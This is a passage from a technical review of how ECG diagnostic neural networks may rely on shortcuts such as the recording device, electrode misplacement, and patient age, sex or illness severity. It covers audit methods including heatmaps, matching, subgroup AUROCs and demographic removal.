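These results do not show that any ECG product in use relies on the device. The auditors trained the diagnostic heads themselves, on data with an unusually strong link between device and diagnosis, and did not audit the diagnostic classifiers that ECGFounder's developers had trained. A hospital that trained its own head on ECGs from machines with similar mixes of patients could get a result closer to the one from the weakly linked pair.

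The heads were also linear, and the foundation models stayed fixed. Developers often continue training the whole network on their own data, which could make it rely more or less on the recording device. The audit covered only one version of each model and one yes-or-no diagnosis. A correction that passes the test applies only to the link between these two devices and this diagnosis, so a third machine would need a new audit.

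Researchers could test the hardware more specifically by passing ECGs from one machine through a copy of the other machine's filter, then counting how many of the model's diagnoses change. The patient, year and label would stay the same. Vendors often don't disclose their filter settings, but researchers could try a range of common ones.

### What a heatmap could have shown

The main audit did not include a heatmap, and an ordinary one would probably have been of little use. Filtering affects the whole recording, so the map would have no single place to mark. A highlighted ST segment, like a highlighted QRS complex in the heart-failure study, could reflect either the recorder's filter or the heart.

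A heatmap of frequencies is better suited to this problem. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, place two extra layers in front of a trained network. One converts the signal into its frequencies and the other converts it back, so the network's output does not change. LRP can then continue one step further and divide the score among the frequencies:

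R_k = r_k Σₙ cos(2πkn/N − φ_k) · Rₙ/xₙ

Rₙ is the relevance of sample n in the ordinary heatmap, xₙ is the voltage at that sample, and N is the number of samples. r_k and φ_k are the strength and phase of frequency k.

For a network that recognised a speaker's sex from a voice recording, the ordinary heatmap was spread almost evenly over the loud parts. The frequency map showed that the network used a tone between 180 and 200 Hz and its multiples, which are typical of female voices. For a network that classified single heartbeats, the frequency map showed that the network focused on the mean of the signal. Both a recorder's high-pass filter and the way researchers cut out each heartbeat can change that mean.

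If CLEF-Small's head had used mains hum, a frequency map might have shown a peak at 50 Hz. But the map would not show that a network recognises a machine by the frequencies the machine's filter removes. The relevance R_k is proportional to the strength r_k, so a frequency absent from the recording gets no relevance, even if its absence determined the diagnosis.

The auditors could also have compared the maps of the exposed and control heads for the same ECG. Both heads used the same frozen network, so any difference between the maps would come from the heads. The comparison might have suggested which part of the signal to alter in a follow-up experiment to test whether the hardware was responsible.

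## Where the electrodes were placed

Two recordings of the same heart on the same machine can differ because staff do not always put the electrodes in the same places. A chest electrode may sit too high, or a cable meant for the left arm may end up on the right. Both errors change the recorded shape of the heartbeat. If they happen more often in patients with a particular diagnosis, a network could use them to predict that diagnosis.

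### What misplaced electrodes do to the tracing

The electrodes for V1 and V2 belong on either side of the breastbone in the fourth intercostal space, the gap below the fourth rib. Staff often put them one or two spaces too high. From there, the main electrical forces of the ventricles point more directly away from the electrodes, so the small upward R wave at the start of the QRS complex can shrink or disappear. Doctors read a missing R wave in these leads as a sign of a scar, so a healthy person can appear to have had a heart attack in the septum, the wall between the ventricles.

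Abobaker and Rana (2021), in *V1 and V2 pericordial leads misplacement and its negative impact on ECG*, add that the same error can imitate an acute heart attack or a partial block of the right bundle branch. They recommend checking the P wave, which in most healthy people rises and then dips in a correctly placed V1 and points upward in V2. If the electrodes are too high, the P wave in V1 can become entirely negative.

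A case on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog shows how much electrode placement can change an ECG. A young man had fainted, and his ECG nearly met the criteria for Brugada syndrome, an inherited disorder that can cause sudden death. The technician found that she had placed electrodes V1 and V2 one rib space too high. When she repeated the ECG with them at the right level, the pattern was gone.

Swapped limb cables have a more predictable effect. Exchanging the arm cables inverts lead I and swaps leads II and III. The chest leads stay the same because their reference voltage is an average of three limbs, which doesn't depend on which arm has which cable. According to *Simulating Arbitrary Electrode Reversals in Standard 12-Lead ECG*, the resulting inverted T waves can suggest a heart attack in the side wall of the left ventricle. An inverted P wave in lead I usually reveals the error.

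### Why placement could go with a diagnosis

Staff who record an ECG in an emergency have less time to place the electrodes carefully. The same paper cites swap rates of 0.4% in ordinary clinical settings and 4% in intensive care. *A Study of the Frequency of Lead Reversal at a Tertiary Care* found swaps in 1.5% of one hospital's ECGs and describes swaps as more common in emergency and critical care.

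However, swaps are too rare to be a strong shortcut on their own. If a share p of the cases and a share q of the non-cases have some yes-or-no feature, ranking ECGs by that feature gives

AUROC = 0.5 + (p − q)/2

Even if every case came from intensive care and every non-case from an ordinary clinic, rates of 4% and 0.4% would give an AUROC of only 0.518.

Misplaced chest electrodes are much more common. In *Reliable Deep Learning–Based Detection of Misplaced Chest Electrodes During Electrocardiogram Recording*, Rjoob, Bond and colleagues (2021) cite estimates that misplacement affects 40% to 60% of recordings. If, hypothetically, the rate were 60% among cases and 40% among non-cases, placement alone would give an AUROC of 0.60, nearly as high as the 0.64 in the earlier example of two cohorts with different rates of diabetes.

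Several things could produce such a difference. Staff find the spaces between the ribs by touch, which is harder in patients with obesity, who also have heart disease more often. Breast tissue can lead staff to place the outer chest electrodes lower or farther from the heart, which might help a network predict sex. Body shape matters even when the electrodes are in the right place, because the height of the heart in the chest varies between people.

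Electrode placement also differs between professions. Rjoob and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 20% of cardiologists and 50% of nurses place V1 and V2 correctly. If nurses record ECGs on a ward and technicians record them in a clinic, electrode position becomes a marker of the site, as the recording machine can be.

Electrode placement is most clearly linked to diagnosis when doctors change it on purpose. *Alternative Lead ECG Placements* describes how doctors who suspect Brugada syndrome move V1 and V2 up to the second intercostal space, where the typical pattern is easier to see. A network trained on these recordings pooled with standard ECGs from healthy people could tell the two groups apart almost perfectly by electrode position, which has nothing to do with how the heart works.

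### Reading the placement from the ECG

Rjoob and colleagues tested whether a network can detect misplaced V1 and V2 electrodes. They used body surface maps from 453 patients, recorded at 117 points on the torso at once. A third of the patients had a normal ECG, a third had a previous heart attack and a third had thickened heart muscle.

For each patient, the researchers took one heartbeat recorded with V1 and V2 in the correct positions and the same heartbeat recorded one or two intercostal spaces higher. The patient, machine and moment of recording were the same, which rules out most other explanations. Half of the examples came from misplaced electrodes, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

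| Displacement of V1 and V2 | Accuracy of the best network | Accuracy of the best conventional classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Two spaces too high | 93.0% | about 92% |
| One space too high | 74.7% | about 70% |

Eleven physicians also judged 30 of the tracings, half of which were recorded with electrodes two spaces too high. They were right 60% of the time, although the researchers had told them what to look for.

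Displacement by a single space is much harder to detect. A network that detected it with 74.7% accuracy could use only about half of the advantage in the invented example, and the AUROC from placement would fall from 0.60 to about 0.55. A network that reads all twelve leads might do better. Rjoob and colleagues warned that accuracy could be lower in practice because staff misplace electrodes in many different ways.

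Networks can detect placement errors in routine recordings as well. *Explainable AI for ECGs*, from the University of California, San Francisco, describes a network that assigns ECGs to 38 classes, including "lead misplacement". Its AUROC for that class, measured against cardiologists' reports, was 0.841. This was the lowest of the 38, perhaps because cardiologists overlook many of these errors. The network also diagnosed diseases, so information about placement was available inside a diagnostic model.

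Swapped limb electrodes are easier to detect. In *Detecting and Correcting Electrocardiogram Limb-Lead Electrode Swapping via Deep Learning*, Pandey, Reyna and colleagues trained a network on simulated swaps and reached an AUROC of 0.99. The network also flagged 4.34% of the unaltered PTB-XL recordings as possibly swapped, but many of these could be false alarms, since its accuracy on the simulated data was 97%.

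These results show that placement is decodable, not that a diagnosis depends on it.

### Misled by placement, or trained to use it

Unusual electrode placement can mislead a network even if placement had no link to disease in its training data. A network that has learned that a missing R wave in V1 and V2 indicates a scar can make the wrong diagnosis when a misplaced electrode is the cause, as can a cardiologist. The program described in *Arrhythmia Classification from the Abductive Interpretation of Short Single-Lead ECG Records* (2017) was more likely to call upside-down recordings abnormal because their waves had unusual shapes. Its developers attributed the inversion to misplaced electrodes.

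A network that has learned electrode placement as a proxy for disease makes a different error. If its training data came from an emergency department where high electrodes were common and a clinic where they were rare, it could raise its score for any disease that was more common in the emergency department when it detected high electrodes, even if high electrodes don't imitate that disease. It would score well on new patients from the same two places, while a network that only mistakes the effects of high electrodes for disease would lose accuracy there.

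The remedies also differ. Training on ECGs with simulated placement errors in every group could make a network less prone to mistakes when electrodes are misplaced. To remove a proxy, researchers have to break the link between placement and diagnosis in the training data, which requires knowing where the electrodes were, and most collections do not record this.

### Diagnostic networks given misplaced recordings

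Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent and Robust Artificial Intelligence-Driven Electrocardiogram Model for Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, tested a commercial network that detects a weakly pumping heart. They took ECGs from 681 patients at one Korean hospital and recalculated the leads as if staff had mixed up the limb cables. Four cables can be attached to four limbs in 24 ways, but swapping the two leg cables makes almost no difference, which leaves 12 distinct tracings.

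With the cables in the right places, the AUROC was 0.971 and the network detected 88 of the 98 patients with a weak heart. Across the 12 arrangements, the AUROC ranged from 0.893 to 0.971, and the network detected between 79 and 91 of these patients. The AUROC fell below 0.9 only when the right arm and left leg cables were swapped, which inverts lead II, or in an equivalent arrangement. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the network.

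Swapped limb cables can therefore worsen the network's predictions, though usually not by much. The test reveals less about whether the network uses a swap as a proxy for disease, because the researchers applied each swap to all the patients. If the network raised everyone's score by the same amount, false alarms would increase, but the ranking of patients and the AUROC would not change.

*LVCG* (2026) introduced a network that converts the twelve leads into a three-dimensional picture of the heart's electrical activity, and simulated misplaced electrodes by altering the table of directions used in this conversion. Moderate changes had little effect on performance across six diagnostic benchmarks, but a rotation of 150 degrees reduced it substantially. Rotating all the leads together is not the same as moving two electrodes up the chest, and the developers acknowledge that the network still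 needs testing on patients with documented misplacement.

Hamada, Amemiya and colleagues (2026) came closest to that test in *Temporal Variability and Influence of Measurement Conditions of AI‐Based Atrial Fibrillation Risk* by moving the electrodes on real people. They used a commercial ECG machine whose built-in network takes an ECG with a normal rhythm and estimates the risk that the person has already had atrial fibrillation, on a four-level scale from low to high. Some of the researchers had helped to develop the network.

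The researchers attached all the electrodes to 30 people at the start and then moved only the cables. One recording had the standard placement, and others had all six chest electrodes one rib space too high or too low, or the limb electrodes on the torso. About 15 minutes after the first recording, they repeated the standard one.

| Compared with the first standard recording | Risk level changed | Changed by two or three levels |
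|---|---|---|
| Standard placement again | 13 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Chest electrodes one space higher | 14 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Chest electrodes one space lower | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Left-leg electrode on the torso | 17 of 30 | 5 of 30 |

Hamada and colleagues concluded that moving the chest electrodes influenced the estimate. The evidence is weak, because the estimate often changed even when the electrodes were not moved. Nine people had a large change in only one of the two conditions, six with the lowered electrodes and three with the plain repeat. That split could easily arise by chance.

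The effect looks larger against another baseline. In 149 other patients, two standard recordings made within four minutes of each other differed by two levels in only 5%. This may be the fairer comparison, because the shifted recordings also seem to have been made soon after the first one, although the patients were different.

With the electrodes too high, the risk level rose in six people and fell in eight. With the electrodes too low, it rose in 11 and fell in eight. If the network had learned to associate high or low placement with atrial fibrillation, most people's risk levels should have changed in the same direction. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect of this kind, and it did not examine electrode placement in the network's training data.

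There is fair evidence that misplaced electrodes can mislead a diagnostic network, but almost none that a network has learned to use electrode placement as a proxy. Nobody appears to have published a test designed to check for this.

### Recording the same patient twice

Such a test would record the same patients with two electrode placements and give both recordings to the same diagnostic network, without retraining it. For each diagnosis, the researchers would calculate the average change in the network's score f:

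D = mean[f(x_high) − f(x_correct)]

The two recordings should be simultaneous, because Hamada and colleagues found so much variation over 15 minutes. Simultaneous recording is practical, since researchers in India connected two identical recorders to each patient, one for the standard leads and one for raised chest leads (in *Standard Poster Abstracts for the 17th Asia Pacific Heart Rhythm Society (APHRS)*). Body surface maps serve the same purpose, so the 453 patients Rjoob and colleagues studied could provide a first test if the network received all twelve leads.

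*Effect of electrode positioning on ECG interpretation by computer* tested an older computer program by using 746 body surface maps to simulate shifted electrodes. Moving the electrodes up or down caused important changes in the program's classification in at most 6% of cases, and moving them sideways did so in less than 1.5%.

A large D would show that the network's diagnosis depends on electrode placement, but it wouldn't explain why. Placing V1 too high would raise the score for an old heart attack whether the network was misled by the altered signal or had learned to use placement as a proxy for the diagnosis. Researchers would therefore need a control network trained on data in which placement and diagnosis were unrelated, like the control Mussabayeva and colleagues used for the recording device. If D were clearly larger for the original network than for the control, that would suggest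 the original had learned the link between placement and diagnosis in its training data.

When the training data do not record electrode placement, a detector like that of Rjoob and colleagues could estimate it. Researchers could also look at diagnoses that a high electrode does not mimic, such as diabetes. If the diabetes score consistently rose when electrodes were placed high, that would be hard to explain unless the network had learned to associate placement with the disease.

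Testing a model on swapped limb electrodes doesn't require a second recording, because a computer can calculate the swapped leads exactly from the original ones. But limb swaps are rare, so testing misplaced chest electrodes is more important.

### Why a heatmap would look normal

A misplaced electrode changes the size and shape of the heart's waves on the ECG, whereas a pacing spike or a burst of noise leaves a separate mark. If a network predicted disease from the effects of a V1 electrode placed too high, a heatmap would probably highlight the QRS complex or the T wave in V1 and V2. A cardiologist looking for an old heart attack would examine the same places and might take the heatmap as confirmation.

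*What was AI thinking*, a 2021 conference abstract, contains direct evidence of this. It describes a network trained only to distinguish correct from misplaced V1 and V2 electrodes, using tracings from 453 patients. The network classified 92.6% of the tracings correctly. Its heatmaps gave most weight to the P wave (56%), the T wave (55%) and the R wave (48%), and little to the S wave, the downward part of the QRS complex. Someone who saw only these maps could easily think the network was diagnosing heart disease.

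The emphasis on the P wave matches the advice of Abobaker and Rana, so a cardiologist who suspected electrode misplacement might have recognised it as a sign. But the P wave in V1 also changes when the left atrium is enlarged, and a heatmap cannot show whether a network has learned to detect misplacement or enlargement.

Testing with medical concepts has the same limitation. Lee and colleagues used TCAV to show that abnormal Q waves, which are early downward deflections, raised their network's score for a weak heart, and took this as a sign that the network is consistent with medical knowledge. But a V1 electrode placed too high can produce a similar deflection in a healthy person, so a high score for the concept doesn't show whether the wave came from a scar or a misplaced electrode.

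## Age, sex and general illness

Every ECG reflects the patient's age, sex and general health, and a technician cannot remove these effects the way they can correct a misplaced electrode.

### Reading age and sex from an ECG

Attia and colleagues (2019) trained a network on half a million recordings for *Age and sex estimation using artificial intelligence from standard 12-lead ECGs*. *Artificial intelligence-predicted ECG age gap as a biomarker* (Barthels, Verhofstadt and colleagues, 2025) gives the network's average error in estimating age as 6.9 years.

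Networks can also easily predict sex from an ECG. Karabayir, Celik and colleagues (2025), in *Electrocardiographic sex index*, used ECGs from 754,761 American patients and reported an AUROC of 0.95 on patients held back for testing and 0.92 on ECGs from two Chinese hospitals.

Studies of children help show where the sex signal comes from. In *Artificial Intelligence Enhanced Electrocardiogram Analysis for Age and Sex Classification in Youth*, the AUROC for sex was 0.95 in adolescents and young adults, but accuracy was only moderate in younger children. *Pediatric sex estimation using AI-enabled ECG analysis* (O'Sullivan, Anjewierden and colleagues, 2024) studied the influence of puberty in 90,133 patients aged 18 or under. Mayo Clinic's *Predicting biological sex across pediatric development with AI-enabled ECG assistance* (2026) describes a later multicentre study of how this signal develops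 through childhood. If the signal grows with puberty, much of it probably comes from hormones and body build, though electrode placement may still contribute in adults.

### What ranking by age is worth

Suppose that people with a disease are 70 years old on average and people without it 55, and that ages in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 years. Ranking everyone by age gives

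AUROC = Φ(15 / (15√2)) ≈ 0.76

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

A network has to estimate age from the ECG, so it does a little worse than it would with the true age. In the study by Barthels and colleagues, the estimate rose by 0.675 years for each year of true age, with a standard deviation of about 8.5 years around that line. Ranking the same people by this estimate would give an AUROC of about 0.71. A network could therefore reach 0.71 for this disease even if all it had learned about the disease was that older people have it more often.

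### A heatmap of sex

Hicks, Isaksen and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis*, used heatmaps to study how a network recognises sex. They trained it on 8,939 people from one Danish population study and tested it on 6,667 from another. It identified sex correctly in 89% of the test group, a task cardiologists find nearly impossible.

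The researchers adapted Grad-CAM to produce a map for each lead, then averaged the maps. The averaged map highlighted the QRS complex, especially the downslope of the R wave, where the voltage falls from its peak.

To check the maps, they replaced one wave in each test heartbeat with a straight line and measured the accuracy again. It fell from 88.8% to 87.5% without the P wave, 79.8% without the T wave and 62.4% without the QRS complex. Always guessing "female" would have been 51% accurate. The QRS complex therefore mattered most, consistent with the maps, but the T wave mattered more than one would expect from maps that highlight mainly the R wave.

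A second check gave only weak support to the specific claim about the downslope. A simple statistical model using only QRS duration identified sex correctly in 69% of people. Adding the heights and timing of the R and S waves, which determine the slope, raised this to 73%. Most of the network's advantage came from something else, or from a more complicated use of the same wave.

Hicks and colleagues present the downslope as a possible new insight into how men's and women's hearts differ. The same map would be a concern in an audit, because a network trained to detect bundle branch block or thickened heart muscle could produce it while relying on the patient's sex.

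Barthels and colleagues averaged saliency maps over 4,096 patients and found that the P wave had the most influence on their network's estimates of age. A missing P wave is also a classic sign of atrial fibrillation, so a highlighted P wave would look reassuring in a network for detecting that condition, even if the network were relying on age. The age network's average error was larger in patients with atrial fibrillation (8.9 years) than in those with a normal rhythm (7.9 years), which is consistent with its use of the P wave.

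### The gap between ECG age and true age

Researchers have proposed using the errors of networks that estimate age. If a network estimates that a 50-year-old is 60, the person's heart may have aged faster than usual. Several studies have linked estimates far above a person's true age to heart disease and death.

Barthels and colleagues examined a flaw in the ECG age gap, which is the age a network predicts from an ECG minus the patient's true age. They trained a network on the first ECG of 40% of 234,586 patients at a Belgian hospital and kept half of the patients for testing. The average error in the test group was 7.9 years, similar to that of earlier networks. But the gap had a correlation of −0.54 with true age, so the network tended to overestimate the ages of young people and underestimate those of old people.

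This happens because training minimises the squared error. When an ECG is ambiguous, the safest estimate is the average age of everyone with a similar ECG, which pulls all estimates towards the middle. The fitted line in this study was

estimated age = 17.7 + 0.675 × true age

This gives an estimate of 38 for a 30-year-old, a gap of +8 years, and 72 for an 80-year-old, a gap of −8. Even if a network guessed 56 for everybody, larger gaps would "predict" longer life, because the people with the largest gaps would be the youngest.

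The correction has two steps. Barthels and colleagues first subtract the estimate expected at the patient's age from the actual estimate:

corrected gap = estimated age − (17.7 + 0.675 × true age)

The true relationship is slightly curved, so the researchers then subtracted the average corrected gap for each year of age. They used a single average for patients above 95, because there were too few for separate ones. They took all these values from a separate validation set. Afterwards, the correlation between gap and age in the test group was 0.00.

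The study compared patients whose ECG looked clearly younger than their age with those whose ECG looked clearly older. The cut-off was 8.0 years for the original gap between ECG age and actual age, and 6.7 years for the corrected gap.

| | Original gap: ECG looks younger | Original gap: ECG looks older | Corrected gap: ECG looks younger | Corrected gap: ECG looks older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.0% | 20.9% | 19.4% | 26.8% |
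| High blood pressure | 69.6% | 56.6% | 55.2% | 69.7% |
| High cholesterol | 52.2% | 38.1% | 43.1% | 49.6% |
| Smoking | 40.8% | 48.7% | 43.4% | 48.5% |
| Survival | Worse | Better | Better | Worse |

With the original gap, patients with older-looking ECGs seemed healthier and lived longer. The correction reversed both results. Smoking is a good control because it was almost unrelated to age in these patients. Its association with the gap had the same direction before and after the correction.

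The correction made almost no difference in a survival model that included true age. Each additional year of gap raised the risk of death by 2.0% with or without it. This is because the first step of the correction only adds a multiple of age and a constant to the gap. A model that includes age can account for both, so the effect of the gap stays the same and only the effect of age changes.

Earlier studies that adjusted their survival curves for age and sex are therefore less vulnerable than the raw gap suggests. When Barthels and colleagues adjusted their curves for age, patients with younger-looking ECGs also lived longer.

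After adjustment for smoking, diabetes, blood pressure and other risk factors, a ten-year gap between ECG-predicted age and true age was associated with a 15% higher risk of death, whereas ten years of true age above 50 roughly tripled the risk. Even the remaining association may not reflect ageing. In the same model, people with high cholesterol had a 43% lower risk of death, which suggests that treatment or the selection of hospital patients had distorted some of the estimates. Nobody can check the gap directly, because there is no independent measure of a heart's age.

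### One signal behind many blood tests

A network can also detect that a patient is very ill without recognising the illness. Age and a fast heartbeat may contribute to this. In the preprint *ECG-LabWAS*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of shared signal in a network that predicts blood test results.

Researchers further trained ECGFounder, the foundation model from the device audit, on single-lead recordings from emergency patients at Stanford. The network learned to predict 89 possible abnormalities across 50 laboratory tests, with high and low values counted separately. The researchers then applied it unchanged to 115,921 patients in MIMIC-IV. In both datasets, 33 abnormalities met the same criteria, including an AUROC above 0.60. The model performed best on raised NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, with an AUROC of 0.84 in both datasets.

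External validation cannot rule out a shared signal, because very ill patients have many abnormal blood values in every hospital.

To look for one, the researchers compared the real results with the predictions. For each pair of abnormalities they calculated the φ coefficient, a correlation for yes-or-no variables:

φ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patients with each abnormality, and p₁₂ is the share with both. The researchers turned the network's scores into yes-or-no predictions, with as many positive predictions for each abnormality as there were real cases.

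In MIMIC-IV, the average size of φ was 0.12 for the real results and 0.25 for the predictions, so the predictions were about twice as strongly correlated with one another. For example, a raised anion gap, which can indicate too much acid in the blood, and an unusually wide variation in red blood cell size were nearly independent in the real results (φ = 0.07), but the network's predictions of them were correlated (φ = 0.59). A single component accounted for 59% of the variation across all 33 scores.

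Liu and colleagues consider this consistent with a common signal of illness severity. Their analysis cannot identify the component, and they note that information about age and heart rate in the ECG may have contributed. Some of the coupling may have come from poor recordings, which could disturb all the scores at once.

Some abnormalities did have a signal of their own. If a score is specific to one abnormality, it should detect that abnormality better than any of the other 32 scores do. The potassium score passed this test for low potassium by 0.074 in AUROC, which makes sense because potassium directly affects how heart cells recover after each beat. In MIMIC-IV, 19 of the 33 abnormalities passed. Low sodium failed because the score for low chloride detected it better than the sodium score did. Among patients with low chloride, the AUROC for low sodium was 0.557, little better than chance.

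The same problem affected a prognostic score that combines two blood tests, C-reactive protein and albumin, to measure inflammation and poor nutrition. Liu and colleagues replaced both tests with the network's predictions from the ECG. Deaths in hospital rose from 1.6% at the lowest ECG-based score to 7.7% at the highest, but the ECG-based and blood-based scores agreed in only half of the recordings that had both. The ECG-based score may therefore predict death fairly well but be a poor substitute for the blood tests.

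### Comparing a network with age and sex alone

The easiest audit is to train a simple model on age and sex and report its AUROC next to the network's. In the invented example, that baseline would be 0.76, and a network at 0.78 would have added little. Mussabayeva and colleagues used the same idea in the device audit when they trained heads on age, sex and recording year.

Adding the ECG to a model that already includes age and sex shows what the ECG contributes beyond them. The reverse test, adding age and sex to an ECG network, is less informative. If the score does not change, age and sex may not improve the prediction, or the network may already infer them from the tracing.

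HealthDay's *AI Can Accurately Detect Left Ventricular Dysfunction From Electrocardiograms* (2026) describes a study in which Karabayir and colleagues trained networks to detect three forms of poor heart function. Adding clinical data did not significantly improve the networks. This result is also ambiguous, but other findings are more informative. Models that used only clinical data did not work well on new patients, whereas the ECG networks did. The researchers also tested the networks on children, in whom old age cannot explain a weak heart. The AUROC for clearly weakened pumping was 0.97, compared with 0.90 in the main group. For heart failure in which pumping looks normal, a condition typical of older people, it fell from 0.80 to 0.64. Age may have helped the network detect this second condition in adults, but the test in children included only 142 cases, and the disease may also look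 different in them.

### Matching and subgroups

Matching removes the advantage of age by pairing each patient with a control of the same age and sex, so that ranking by age or sex alone gives an AUROC of 0.5. Graf and colleagues matched their atrial fibrillation patients in this way. *Electrocardiogram Embeddings Beyond Chronological Age for Prediagnostic Cognitive Impairment and Dementia* measures how much the model improves on age alone and also tests it on pairs of people of exactly the same age.

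Matching by decade would be less strict, since a 69-year-old case could have a 60-year-old control. Strict matching discards many patients, however, and the matched group no longer resembles the people in a clinic. It also doesn't control for illness severity unless the researcher measures severity and matches on it too.

Subgroup testing keeps all the patients and calculates the AUROC within each age band. *Detecting Structural Heart Disease from Electrocardiograms via a Generalized Additive Model* (2026) reports the following results for an existing Columbia model that detects structural heart disease:

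| Age | Patients | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 18–59 | 2,124 | 0.830 |
| 60–69 | 1,318 | 0.806 |
| 70–79 | 1,154 | 0.779 |
| 80 and over | 846 | 0.759 |

Age can help very little with prediction within a ten-year age band, so an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.81 there is good evidence that the model detects more than age. The model could still be relying on illness severity, which varies among people of the same age.

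The decline with age is harder to interpret. *Wearable Single-Lead ECG Detects Fine-Grained Structural Heart Disease Through Echo-Report Supervision* (2026) found a similar decline for most of its diagnoses and attributed it to conduction delays and atrial fibrillation, which accumulate in older people and may obscure subtler signs. The width of the age bands could also contribute. For a hypothetical rare disease that becomes 5% more common with each year of age, ranking people by age alone would give an AUROC of 0.54 within a ten-year band but 0.66 between 18 and 59, assuming ages are evenly spread. Age differences within the youngest group may therefore explain some of its higher score. Narrower bands would settle this.

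Subgroup AUROCs also miss one kind of harm. If a network adds the same amount to every old person's score, the ranking within each age group does not change, but a single threshold for everyone will give more false alarms in healthy old people and miss more disease in the young. *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation* includes an audit that can detect this by comparing sensitivity and false-positive rates between patients under 55, those aged 55 to 75 and those over 75, and between men and women.

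Another option is to change the training data. A network trained only on men cannot learn sex as a shortcut, because sex is the same for every patient. Hsieh, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) reported in *Artificial intelligence electrocardiography for left ventricular systolic dysfunction* that performance was maintained when they trained networks on demographically unbalanced data. This suggests that networks do not need the link between sex and disease to detect a weak heart, although a network trained on mixed data could still use it.

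### Removing age and sex from the signal

Researchers at the University of Kansas have built PP-VAE, a model that tries to delete demographic information from ECGs to protect privacy, because an ECG shared for research can reveal personal details about the patient. Shishir and colleagues published the model in *Scientific Reports* in 2026, and the university describes it in *Researchers unveil method for safeguarding privacy of electrocardiograms*.

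PP-VAE is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an ECG into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the recording from them. Its developers combine this with adversarial training, in which a second network is generally trained to predict age or sex from the compressed ECG while the first is trained to make those predictions fail. They then use the compressed ECGs to predict clinical outcomes, according to HospiMedica's *Privacy-Preserving AI Protects Sensitive Information in ECG Data*.

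An auditor could use such a model by training the same diagnostic classifier on the ordinary and the cleaned ECGs. A small fall in the AUROC with the cleaned ECGs would suggest that the diagnosis did not depend much on age or sex. A large fall would be ambiguous, because cleaning may also remove signs of disease that resemble signs of age. The same problem arose when removing the device information from CLEF-Small made its diagnoses worse.

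It is also difficult to confirm that the information is gone. *Challenges of identification and anonymity in time-continuous data from medical environments* reviews an earlier method called PrivECG, which reduced a sex-identification network's accuracy from 88.2% to 52.9%, close to chance. According to the review, the developers tested only one such network, and a different one might still succeed. PrivECG did not remove information about age. Because some diseases are more common in one sex, a correct diagnosis can also reveal a patient's sex.

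*Disentanglement of Demographic and Genetic Factors on the ECG Morphology* uses ECGs from 40,039 healthy volunteers in the UK Biobank. Its autoencoder stores age, sex and some genetic effects in separate parts of the compressed ECG and everything else in another part. An auditor could test a diagnostic classifier on that last part alone, but would first have to show that the method also works in patients, since all the participants were healthy.

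### When age is fair information

Age and sex are real risk factors, and many developers deliberately include them as inputs. *EfficientECG* (2025) combines them with the ECG because its developers found that some abnormalities, such as ST-segment changes, occurred at different rates in different age groups. The Alberta network also received both. It would be a mistake for a cardiologist to ignore a patient's age, so it seems odd to require a network to ignore it.

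Networks may also need the patient's age and sex to interpret the tracing correctly. Women's QRS complexes are shorter on average, so a duration that is typical for a man can be unusually long for a woman. Estimating the patient's sex can therefore help a network reach the right diagnosis. *Artificial Intelligence Enhanced Electrocardiogram Analysis for Age and Sex Classification in Youth* similarly argues for separate standards by age and sex when doctors look for rare conditions in children.

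A network's estimate of sex from the ECG may carry information that recorded sex does not. Karabayir and colleagues turned their network's output into a continuous index and found more illness among men with low values and women with high values. The index predicted clinical outcomes better than recorded sex did.

A doctor can overestimate a patient's risk by treating the network's score as new evidence when it only reflects the patient's age. Suppose that a disease affects 8% of people of the patient's age and that a positive result is twice as common in people with the disease as in people without it. The doctor would combine these figures and estimate a risk of about 15%. But if the network gave a positive result only because the patient is old, the doctor has counted age twice, and the correct figure is still 8%. Reporting the network's accuracy by age would prevent this error, because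 it would show that positive results within a single age group are no more common in people with the disease than in people without it.

Whether a model's reliance on age is a problem also depends on its use. If the model ranks a waiting list by risk, it doesn't matter whether the risk comes from age or from the heart muscle. But when it is used to choose who gets an ultrasound scan for unsuspected disease, a score that mostly follows age will lead to scans for many healthy old people and miss young people with heart failure.

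### Checking a heart-failure score against ultrasound

Another way to audit a network is to check whether its score follows the state of the heart as measured by a different instrument. Stenhede, Orstad and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Associations Between Echocardiographic Traits and AI–ECG Predictions of Heart Failure*, partly because they doubt that heatmaps of digital ECGs can separate real features from confounding noise.

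Researchers studied 8,147 patients of a Norwegian hospital who had an ECG and a heart ultrasound within three days of each other. A network trained on diagnosis codes and NT-proBNP levels, without any ultrasound data, gave each ECG a risk score for heart failure. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between the score and 15 ultrasound measurements.

The strongest correlation, 0.57, was with global longitudinal strain, which measures how much the left ventricle shortens lengthwise as it contracts. The correlation with the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the ventricle pumps out with each beat, was −0.45, so weaker hearts tended to get higher scores. Among patients with a normal ejection fraction, the correlation with strain was still 0.37, which suggests that the score also reflects milder weakness. In 36,286 American patients, the score was similarly related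 to the available measurements.

Age and illness could explain these correlations, because both affect the heart's shape and movement as well as the ECG. The patients' ages varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15.6 years, and the researchers did not adjust for age. Mains hum or filter settings are unlikely to explain the correlations, because the ultrasound machine and the ECG recorder are separate devices.

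A partial correlation would show how much this matters. If r is the correlation between the score and a measurement, and a and b are their correlations with age, the correlation at a fixed age is

(r − ab) / √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

If, hypothetically, the score and longitudinal strain each had a correlation of 0.4 with age, adjusting for age would lower the correlation between them only from 0.57 to 0.49. The speed at which the heart muscle relaxes after a beat falls markedly with age, and it had a correlation of −0.35 with the score. If its correlation with age were −0.6, the same adjustment would weaken that −0.35 to −0.15. The score's link with the heart's pumping strength would probably remain after adjusting for age, but some of its links with relaxation might not.

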